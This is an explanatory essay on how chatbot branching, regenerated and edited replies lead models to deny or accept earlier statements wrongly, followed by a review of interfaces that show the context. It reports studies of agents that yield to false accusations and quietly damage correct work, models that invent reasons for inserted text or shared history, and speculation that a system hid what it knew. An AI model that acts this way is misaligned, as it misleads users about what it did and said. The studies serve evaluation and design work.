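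The *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) has separate tests for whether a chatbot correctly handles details that are in the conversation and details that are not. In the first, the assistant has recommended a project management tool called Linear, and the user later asks which tool it recommended. In the second, the conversation covers a topic but never includes the detail the user asks for, and the correct response is to admit that it is absent. The Friday dispute is probably harder than the second test because the user asserts what the model said instead of asking what the deadline was. The model has to avoid agreeing with that claim as well as avoid inventing an answer.

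Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, measured how often models give in to a false accusation. They ran 14 models as AI agents on 365 tasks. In each task, the agent had correct work, finished by itself or by an earlier session, and then received a message blaming that work for a later problem. The evidence that would have disproved the accusation was in outside systems the agent couldn't reach. According to the researchers, the agent should have kept the work and asked for the missing evidence. The reply "I don't see that in the messages I have" is similar, because it neither accepts nor rejects a claim the model can't check.

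The models differed widely:

| Model | Accepted the false accusation | Damaged the correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The acceptance figures include partial acceptance. Another language model judged the runs and agreed with human experts on 85% of those the experts checked, so small differences between models don't mean much.

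Claude Sonnet 5 accepted few accusations but damaged the work more than three times as often. A model can therefore reject an accusation and still change its behaviour. In the grant example, it might answer that it sees no reply mentioning Friday, then use Friday in the timetable it writes next without saying so. The user can catch this by checking the date in the timetable as well as the model's answer.

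Some tasks included a second message that repeated the accusation more forcefully. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 5 answered, "Holding. No new facts since round one." Another model, GLM-5.2, undid its earlier work. A user who writes "You told me Friday" a second time also adds no evidence about message 2.

When the researchers instructed two of the models to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, acceptance of false accusations fell from 39.4% to 17.3%. A chatbot could have a similar rule for disputed quotations, although this experiment doesn't show whether it would work.

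The experiment's accusations are all false, whereas the user who quotes message 2 in the Friday dispute is right. A model that rejected every accusation would get a perfect score for acceptance, but it would wrongly tell this user "I never said that". None of these three studies is designed to measure how often a model denies a reply that the user saw on another branch. They show that models sometimes accept claims they can't check and sometimes admit that they lack the earlier text, but not how often users would get each of the four answers.

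### When the user edits the model's reply

The model's replies in the context can also contain words it didn't write. Google's AI Studio has let users edit the model's replies as well as their own messages. In *Model Response Editing*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that double-clicking a word to select it opened the editor. Another user says the editor "opens frequently" during normal use. Both wanted a separate edit button, and a later post thanks Google for making a change.

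In *Please enable back editing and deleting AI prompts in AI Studio*, a user reports that an update removed the option to edit or delete any message, including the model's. The problem affected only the desktop layout, and according to a forum reply, users can still edit both prompts and responses. Users might edit a reply on purpose, for example to correct a mistake before continuing, but the double-click complaint shows that they could also open the editor by accident.

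Suppose the grant applicant double-clicks "14" in "Sunday 14 June" to copy it. The editor opens, and a stray keystroke leaves "Sunday 4 June" in the saved reply. The next day, the user notices the odd date and asks about it. If AI Studio sends the edited reply, the model receives:

- message 1, the question and the text of the notice
- message 3 in its edited form, which gives the deadline as Sunday 4 June
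- the user's new question: "Why did you tell me 4 June?"

Nothing in this list shows that a person changed the date. The model may invent a reason for choosing 4 June, or apologise for an error it didn't make. Either answer would be a false admission, but it would match the context, as the false denial "I never said that" did in the Friday dispute.

The model would do better to compare the date with the notice and point out that 4 June comes before the week of 8 June. That answer is correct no matter who wrote "4 June".

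*Synthetic Ownership*, a blog post, describes a model that explained inserted text as the product of its own thinking. According to the blogger, the model didn't hedge or express confusion, and gave a nuanced account of a thought process that never happened. This is a single observation. The post also claims that a model can't distinguish its own text from inserted text at all, which experiments show is too strong.

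### Whether a model recognises words it did not write

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's models would disown a word inserted on their behalf. The study, first released in 2025, used 50 random pairs of a sentence and an unrelated word. For each pair, the test went as follows:

1. The model received the sentence and a request for the first word that came to mind.
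2. The experiment replaced its answer with the unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.

The models typically answered that it was an accident, which was correct in the sense that they had not chosen the word.

A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" doesn't fit. Lindsey therefore repeated the test, but added a pattern associated with "bread" to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) at a point before the inserted answer. The model then claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern only after the inserted answer did not have a similar effect.

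This suggests that the models relied partly on what they had been about to say, not only on how the finished exchange read. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in several other Claude models. The study's success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 comes from a different experiment, in which the model had to notice and name a concept added to its activations.

The inserted answers were single words chosen at random, which are much easier to notice than a plausible date in a full reply. Lindsey used only one or a few wordings for each test, and the change to the activations has no equivalent in ordinary chat. He describes the models' awareness of their internal states as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

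The test also doesn't show that a model keeps a record of what it wrote. According to Lindsey, the model has to estimate how likely it was to produce the words. Its denial is closer to "I wouldn't have said that" than to "I remember not saying that". Such an estimate would be little help with the grant deadline, because if the applicant changed "Sunday 14 June" to "Friday 12 June", the edited reply would contain an answer that the same model had already given on another branch.

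Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test of added concepts with large open-source models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete ones. This is a reason to treat a model's explanation with more caution than its report that something seems wrong, although the study didn't test inserted replies.

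Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to ordinary conversation. They started with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite answer. In one version of the test, the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, and the user then asked for a final choice. In the other two, it was an unfinished passage that the model had to continue.

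When the researchers asked whether any earlier text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the version of the test. It never labelled its own text as inserted. The other results imply that the 9% is for complete earlier replies, the version most like an edited message in AI Studio. The model therefore missed about nine in ten of these replies, even though each contradicted its usual preference.

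In 28% of the cases with a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but didn't identify the reply as inserted. A user who had edited the reply by accident would see the chatbot contradict itself without explanation.

Models recognized their own text more often when asked in other ways, and they behaved differently with other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues also showed models records of software repairs and asked whether they had written the assistant's messages. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "not me", even for most of its own successful repairs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful repairs as their own than failed ones.

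A model that always answers "not me" would catch every edited reply, but it would also deny writing every genuine one. The answer is useful only if the model gives it more often for edited replies than for genuine ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly did. So if it told the grant applicant that it hadn't written "4 June", the applicant couldn't conclude that someone had edited the message.

### Is it gaslighting?

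A user who has just read "Friday" and is then told "I never said that" might accuse the chatbot of gaslighting, which means manipulating someone into doubting their own memory or judgement. In this sense, the user is accusing the chatbot of causing that doubt on purpose.

The effect could occur in the Friday dispute. The user's memory is accurate, but the chatbot contradicts it and the screen shows only the Sunday reply. A user who has forgotten that they regenerated the reply could easily start to doubt themselves.

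An intent to mislead is much harder to establish. The model could deny the Friday reply to mislead the user only if it had some indication that the reply existed, but its context contains only the user's statement and a reply that gives Sunday. The missing reply is enough to explain why the model disagrees, whether or not a language model can have intentions.

The missing reply doesn't fully excuse the model's wording. Saying "never" is an error even when nobody intended to deceive. With the same three messages, the model could have answered "I don't see that in the messages I have" without implying that the user was wrong. The app's developers share responsibility if they show a seamless conversation with no sign that the model is missing a version.

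This error can be hard to detect from the transcript alone. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that play friends and partners for harms such as manipulation. A language model judged each conversation by whether the chatbot had displayed the harmful behaviour, without having to establish a motive. That is a sensible way to look for harm, but a judge given only messages 1, 3 and 4, followed by "I never said that", would find no false statement. It would need message 2 to confirm that the user's memory was accurate.

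#### When the quoted text is present

Now suppose the user never regenerated the reply. The model receives the question, the original reply with Friday in it, and the user's statement. If it answers "I never said that", that answer contradicts text in its context, and a missing branch can't explain the mistake.

Models can be wrong about who wrote text in their context. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families on pairs of words. Sometimes the researchers supplied the second word, and sometimes the model had to think of one. When asked immediately where the second word had come from, every model correctly identified all its own words.

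The models did much worse when they worked through a whole block of word pairs before answering any questions about them. They then identified an average of 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the words that the researchers had supplied. Without feedback on their answers, they identified only 38.5% of their own words and attributed most of them to somebody else. One version of Gemma attributed all of its own words to somebody else in 376 of 400 runs without feedback. Such a consistent error suggests a fixed tendency to answer "not mine".

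The experiment tested isolated words, and the models had to choose between two sources. A full sentence about a deadline may be easier to attribute correctly, and the experiment didn't include the large commercial models that most people use. It does show that a false denial can occur even when no text is missing and there is no plan to mislead anyone.

A stock phrase could have the same result. In *my system denied having memories even though they were*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user describes a system that claimed to be learning something for the first time, although the user's earlier sentence about it was still in the context. One of the four explanations the user considers is that models say "I have no memory of previous conversations" by default. Another, which the user calls "the most interesting explanation, and the least supported", is that the system had reasons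 to hide what it knew.

This is one person's account, and the system may not have been working normally, since it had also adopted a false record as its own memory that morning. But the default phrase shows a risk in the more careful answers to the Friday dispute. "I don't see that in the messages I have" is true only if the reply is missing from the model's context. If the model said this whenever a user quoted an earlier reply, the cautious wording would make a false denial more convincing. The suggestion that the user may have regenerated a reply could also become a routine excuse.

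Models can invent shared history as well as deny it. *FIGS* (2026), a test of how chatbots flatter and accommodate users, includes a conversation about telling an employer about freelance work. The model reassures the user that a woman called Elena already knows of their interest, saying "you told me you once asked her", but the user had never said so. A missing reply can explain why a model fails to confirm something, but not where this detail came from.

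The user can tell some of these cases apart by scrolling up. If the Friday reply isn't in the visible conversation, it may be on another branch, and the model's denial may be an honest mistake. If the reply is there, the app could still have left it out of the context, for example because a very long chat had reached its length limit. That is unlikely after three short messages, so in the grant example, "I never said that" would simply be wrong.

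## Interfaces that show which messages the model will receive

A user who suspects that a chatbot is missing part of the conversation usually has to infer this from its answers. An interface could show the context directly. Several experimental tools draw the conversation as a map of branches, and at least one previews what it will send to the model.

Whether branching in these tools improves the model's replies is a separate question from whether users know which messages the model has received. The model might write better replies from a shorter context while the user doesn't know which messages are missing.

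### How the designs work

In the birthday dinner example, the user edited the first message to change fifteen guests to fifty, which left the mention of a nut allergy on the old branch. Each design would handle this plan differently.

*Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) presents CanvasConvo as an addition to ordinary chat. It lets the user create a branch from any message. The branch copies the conversation up to that point and continues separately. A badge in the chat marks where the branch starts and shows a preview when the user hovers over it. A second view, the canvas, displays each message as a box and gives each branch its own zone.

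Hovering over a box highlights the path that leads to it. If the user had branched after the discussion of wine, they could see that the new branch includes the allergy. A separate panel shows uploaded files, system instructions and goals that the software has inferred. But Amin and colleagues don't describe a view that combines the path and the panel's contents into the list the model receives.

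*ChatGraPhT* (Kimm and Tan, 2025) describes three prototypes. The first, ChatGPTree, keeps the vertical list of an ordinary chat but lets the user add a prompt under any earlier reply. The model receives only the messages on the path from the start of the conversation to the new prompt. The screen still lists messages in chronological order, so the user has to work out which ones are on that path. The second prototype draws the same tree on a canvas.

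The third, ChatGraPhT, can also merge branches, because one prompt can follow several replies. The user could select the chilli and the crumble and write a prompt beneath both, which would bring the allergy into the new plan. Editing a message updates everything after it. If the user edited the guest count, the dessert and wine discussions should stay in place, with new answers for fifty guests.

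ChatGraPhT's map doesn't fully determine the context, because one AI agent monitors the whole canvas and gives guidance that a second agent uses when generating replies. Material from an unconnected branch could therefore influence an answer. Kimm and Tan don't describe any view that shows the exact text the model receives.

ThoughtDAG, an open-source app, shows a conversation as a map of linked boxes, each holding a question and its answer. The links determine the context. According to ThoughtDAG's *Make LLM context visible and editable*, the software follows the links leading into a new question, puts the earlier exchanges in order and sends them to the model. Deleting a link leaves an exchange on the map but removes it from the next request.

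The user could link the dessert exchange to the question about fifty guests. But the dessert exchange is itself linked to the lasagne for fifteen, so the model might also receive the old quantities. A preview labelled "Will send" would help the user check, because it lists the included exchanges and counts their tokens. In the app's demonstration, a research summary recommends hot pot because an unrelated question about dinner is still linked. Deleting the link removes 47 tokens from a request of 1,284, and the app displays the difference.

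Of these designs, this one comes closest to a list of messages that the user can inspect. However, the demonstration identifies the exchanges by short titles, so a user might still have to open them to check the wording.

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes ContextBranch, a code library for developers that has no chat window. A developer saves the conversation at a checkpoint, creates branches from it and switches between them. The model receives only the active branch, but the developer can "inject" selected messages from another branch.

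Injection can change the order of the conversation, so someone who knows which messages are present could still be wrong about their order. The library inserts the copied messages directly after the shared history, before any messages already on the receiving branch. In one example, a developer copies a single reply from a discussion of Rust into a discussion of Python. The model receives the reply without the question that prompted it, and before six messages that were already on the Python branch.

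| Design | What the user sees | What the model receives | Can the user inspect the exact list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanvasConvo | A chat and a map of its branches | The copied history and the messages on the current branch | No, but the map highlights the path |
| ChatGPTree | A chronological list with branches | The path from the new prompt to the start | No |
| ChatGraPhT | A map with branches that can merge | The linked messages, with guidance from an agent | No |
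| ThoughtDAG | A map whose links control the context | The exchanges that links connect to the question | Largely, through a preview |
| ContextBranch | Nothing, unless a developer builds an interface | The active branch and any injected messages | Only through code or stored files |

### What users knew about the context

Amin and colleagues gave CanvasConvo to 24 people for five days and paid each €20. Most already used chatbots often, and many were students, researchers or software engineers. They began with a set task of choosing a topic, such as a learning plan, drafting a version with the AI and exploring alternatives. The instructions encouraged them to create several branches and use the canvas. They then used the tool for their own work. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary chat.

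Participants gave CanvasConvo an average score of 78.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, above the benchmark of 68. 96% agreed that it helped them maintain an overview, and 83% felt in control of the conversation. Average workload ratings were low to moderate, at 3.29 for effort, 2.83 for mental demand and 1.67 for annoyance.

The activity logs are less conclusive. Participants created 79 branches, but the assigned task encouraged them to. They opened branches 93 times, but this may include opening branches they had just created, so it doesn't show that they often returned to them later. The chat accounted for 47.2% of recorded interactions and the canvas for 28.3%.

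In the interviews, one participant found switching between the chat and the canvas confusing. Another never used the canvas and instead scrolled up out of habit. A third wanted to merge ideas from different branches, which CanvasConvo doesn't support.

Amin and colleagues report that several participants were unsure what information a branch had, although the branches worked correctly. One of them, a generative AI researcher who rated himself an expert, complained, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." Inexperience is unlikely to explain his confusion. Amin and colleagues suggest marking the shared history or adding a summary to each branch, but they haven't tested either idea.

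A map can therefore help people find their way around a conversation without making the context clear. Participants gave high ratings for control, but a person can feel in control and still be wrong about which messages the model received. Participants reported on their experience, but the study didn't test whether they could identify the messages in a branch or whether branching improved the replies.

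The evidence for ChatGPTree and ChatGraPhT is much weaker, because Kimm and Tan evaluated them without outside participants or a comparison. They tried the prototypes on questions about improving their own design practice. One of them described moving productively between two branches in ChatGPTree, while the other found it "procedural". In ChatGraPhT, large maps became unwieldy and the order of events was hard to follow. The agents' advice was sometimes too frequent or too generic. The evaluation examined whether the tools encouraged reflection, rather than reply quality or users' knowledge of the context.

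Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixed-Initiative Context* that users who ask a chatbot to forget something struggle to tell whether the request worked. Their prototype, Contextify, places a map beside a ChatGPT-style chat and lets users include or exclude individual messages. The software can suggest a new branch, which takes effect only if the user accepts it.

Li and colleagues compared Contextify with an ordinary chat in a user study to learn how people organise the context, how they respond to the AI's suggestions and whether they feel in control. As with CanvasConvo, people could feel in control without knowing which messages the model received.

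### Whether branching improved the replies

Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari measured reply quality, without human users. They wrote 30 software engineering scenarios, each with three stages:

1. The developer explains a problem to the model in five or six exchanges.
2. The developer explores three unrelated topics, with three exchanges on each.
3. The developer asks a final question about the original problem.

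In the linear condition, the model received the whole conversation, including the explorations. In the branched condition, each exploration stayed on its own branch, so the model received only the original discussion and the final question. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a separate GPT-4 session scored them from 1 to 10 without being told which condition each came from.

Branching cut the average context from 31.0 messages to 13.0, a reduction of 58.1%. This follows from the setup, because branching leaves out three explorations of three exchanges each, which contain 18 messages in total.

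The scores show whether leaving them out helped:

| Criterion | Linear | Branched | Change | Reported *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 8.70 | 9.10 | +4.6% | 0.80 |
| Context awareness | 7.37 | 7.87 | +6.8% | 0.87 |
| Overall | 8.46 | 8.67 | +2.5% | 0.73 |

Focus measured whether the reply kept to the question, and context awareness measured whether it used the earlier discussion appropriately. Accuracy hardly changed, from 9.03 to 9.07.

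Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A difference of less than half a point can therefore count as large if most scores are close together.

The published figures imply smaller effects than the reported ones. For focus, the difference is 0.40 and the standard deviations are 0.75 and 0.55, which combine to about 0.66:

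*d* = 0.40 / 0.66 ≈ 0.61

Because each scenario appears in both conditions, *d* can also be calculated from the paired test. Dividing the test statistic, 3.52, by the square root of 30 gives 0.64. For context awareness, the two methods give 0.63 and 0.67. These are medium effects.

The linear condition was also deliberately difficult. In one scenario, the developer wants to reorganise 600 lines of code but also discusses changing databases, adding live notifications and speeding up image delivery. When the developer returns to the code, the linear reply mentions the database and the notifications, while the branched reply stays on the original problem. Someone whose tangents were closer to the main topic might benefit less from branching, or might need some of the material it leaves out.

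Branching improved 20 of the 30 scenarios, left nine unchanged and made one slightly worse. Some didn't change because the final question repeated all the necessary details. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may be harder to distract.

The experiment supports the claim that branching can improve replies when a conversation contains irrelevant tangents, but it provides no evidence about what users know. Even when branching improves replies, it could lead to more apparent denials, because the developer would remember 18 messages that the model didn't receive.

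ThoughtDAG also tests whether changing the context can repair a model's answers after a false claim has been added to a synthetic conversation. The test covered four models, nine kinds of task and three distances between the false claim and the final question. In 72 cases, a model answered correctly from the original conversation but wrongly once the false claim was added.

| Repair | Correct answers afterwards |
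|---|---|
| Remove only the false claim | 68 of 72 |
| Remove the claim and regenerate the later messages that depended on it | 71 of 72 |
| Remove the claim and all the later messages it had affected | 72 of 72 |

Removing the source of an error usually corrected the answer, but in four cases the later messages still led to a wrong one. The near-perfect results are less impressive than they look because the test counted only cases that the model had answered correctly from clean text. The developer ran each case once and had no human participants, so the pilot doesn't show whether the map or the preview helps people find an error.

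### Simpler measures for ordinary chat apps

Most people who regenerate a reply don't want to manage a map. Five simpler measures could be added to an ordinary chat, and three earlier examples are useful for comparing them:

- **Regeneration:** The user remembers a warning about two medicines, but the model receives only the permissive reply.
- **Edit:** The user changes the number of dinner guests and loses the mention of a nut allergy.
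- **Unrequested branch change:** The user left a story about Tomas in the evening, but the page shows one about Ines the next morning.

The ratings below are judgements based on how the measures would work, because none of the studies compares them.

| Measure | Regeneration | Edit | Unrequested branch change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before editing | No help | Helps before the text disappears | No help |
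| Lasting mark where versions exist | Helps | Helps if the user scrolls up to it | Helps the user find the other branch |
| Notice when the active path changes | Adds little | Helps | Helps most |
| View of the message list | Helps if the user opens it | Helps if the user opens it | Helps if the user opens it |
| Note to the model about other versions | Helps the model explain | Helps the model explain | Helps if the user mentions the lost text |

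#### A warning before editing

Claude already shows a notice that an edit will create a branch. A more specific notice could read, "The chatbot won't receive the five messages after this one." The dinner host would then have a reason to check those messages for anything important.

The warning adds a line of text and takes a moment to read, and people who edit often may start to ignore it. To reduce that risk, an app could show it only when an edit removes several messages or at least one message the user wrote.

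In *Conversation Tree Architecture*, Hemanth and Saha (2026) describe a prototype that instead has users choose, whenever they create a branch, whether it receives all of the earlier context or none of it. This would answer the CanvasConvo participant's question about what context a branch has, but it adds a step each time. Neither the more specific warning nor this choice has been tested with users.

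#### A lasting mark where versions exist

Version arrows, when they work, are a lasting sign that a message has other versions, although ChatGPT users lost them in 2026. A label describing how the versions differ would be more useful than a counter. For example, the label beside the permissive reply about the medicines might read "Earlier version: ask a pharmacist first."

A forum user proposes something similar in *Making LLM conversation structure visible for heavily revised workflows*. Their browser extension for ChatGPT shows where a conversation branches without requiring people to hover over those points. The poster claims that this changes people's understanding and prepares them better for their next prompt, but offers no formal test.

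Marks take up space, especially in a chat with dozens of regenerated replies. If a mark includes a short description, it can reveal text that the user wanted to hide from someone looking at the screen, so the description should be optional. A mark shows where branches separate, but not why the user made them. In *Conversation Graph*, a ChatGPT user who branches heavily complains that the small branch indicators leave them to remember the structure.

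#### A notice when the active path changes

The sea story needs a different measure, because the user didn't edit or regenerate anything overnight. When the page opens on another branch, the app could show "This chat has switched to another version" with a link to the previous one. The user could then return to the version with Tomas before asking for the next chapter.

For this to work, the app has to save which branch was active. The stored pointer that tianpan.co recommends would let it compare the current path with the last one. If a fault had changed the pointer as well, the app would need a record of the last message the user sent.

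Frequent notices would be annoying, and after a regeneration they would mostly describe what the user had just done. Showing them only for changes the user didn't request would avoid most of the clutter. This proposal is untested.

#### A view of the message list

A "What the chatbot will receive" button could open the actual list of messages. In the medicine example, the user would see that the warning is missing. ThoughtDAG's preview shows that such a view is possible, but not that users would open or understand it.

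The view has to come from the software that assembles the prompt. If the browser copied the messages on the screen, it would show Ines even when the server was sending the chapters about Tomas. The app should also save the list of messages sent for each reply, because a preview of the next request doesn't show what the model received for earlier ones.

This measure reduces privacy the most. A complete list could include saved memories, retrieved documents and hidden instructions, some of which the user might not want on the screen and some of which the company might refuse to show. The app could replace these with labels such as "one saved memory" and still show the conversation in full. A list of several hundred messages would also be tedious to read, so it would need a search box.

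#### Telling the model that other versions exist

An app could add a short note to the context without including the old reply: "The user regenerated this reply. An earlier version is not included." When the user mentioned the missing warning, the model could more confidently point them to the other version. A similar note after the edit to the dinner plan could explain why the dessert was missing.

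The note would use little of the context. If each note took 30 tokens, the notes for ten regenerated replies would add 300 tokens to every later request. Sending the ten rejected replies instead, at 400 tokens each, would add 4,000.

A note could also mislead the model. If a user falsely claimed that the chatbot had promised a refund, the model might infer that the promise was in the missing version. Even without the earlier text, the note reveals that the user changed something, which they may have wanted to keep private. The app should also leave the note out of the request that generates the replacement, since the note could lead the model to change its answer just to be different from the rejected one. This proposal is untested too.

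#### Which measures to try first

For an ordinary chat app, the best starting point is probably a lasting mark, a notice when the app changes branches without being asked, and a list of the messages the model will receive, which users can open. The mark and the notice reach users who don't suspect a problem, and the list lets users who do suspect one check. A note to the model is a weaker substitute because it helps only after the user mentions the missing text.

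A fair test would measure whether users know which messages the model will receive, rather than how much control they feel they have. Participants could regenerate a reply, edit an early message and reopen a chat on a different branch, and after each change select the messages they think the model will receive next. Comparing their selections with the actual lists, with and without each interface feature, would show whether the feature made their answers more accurate.
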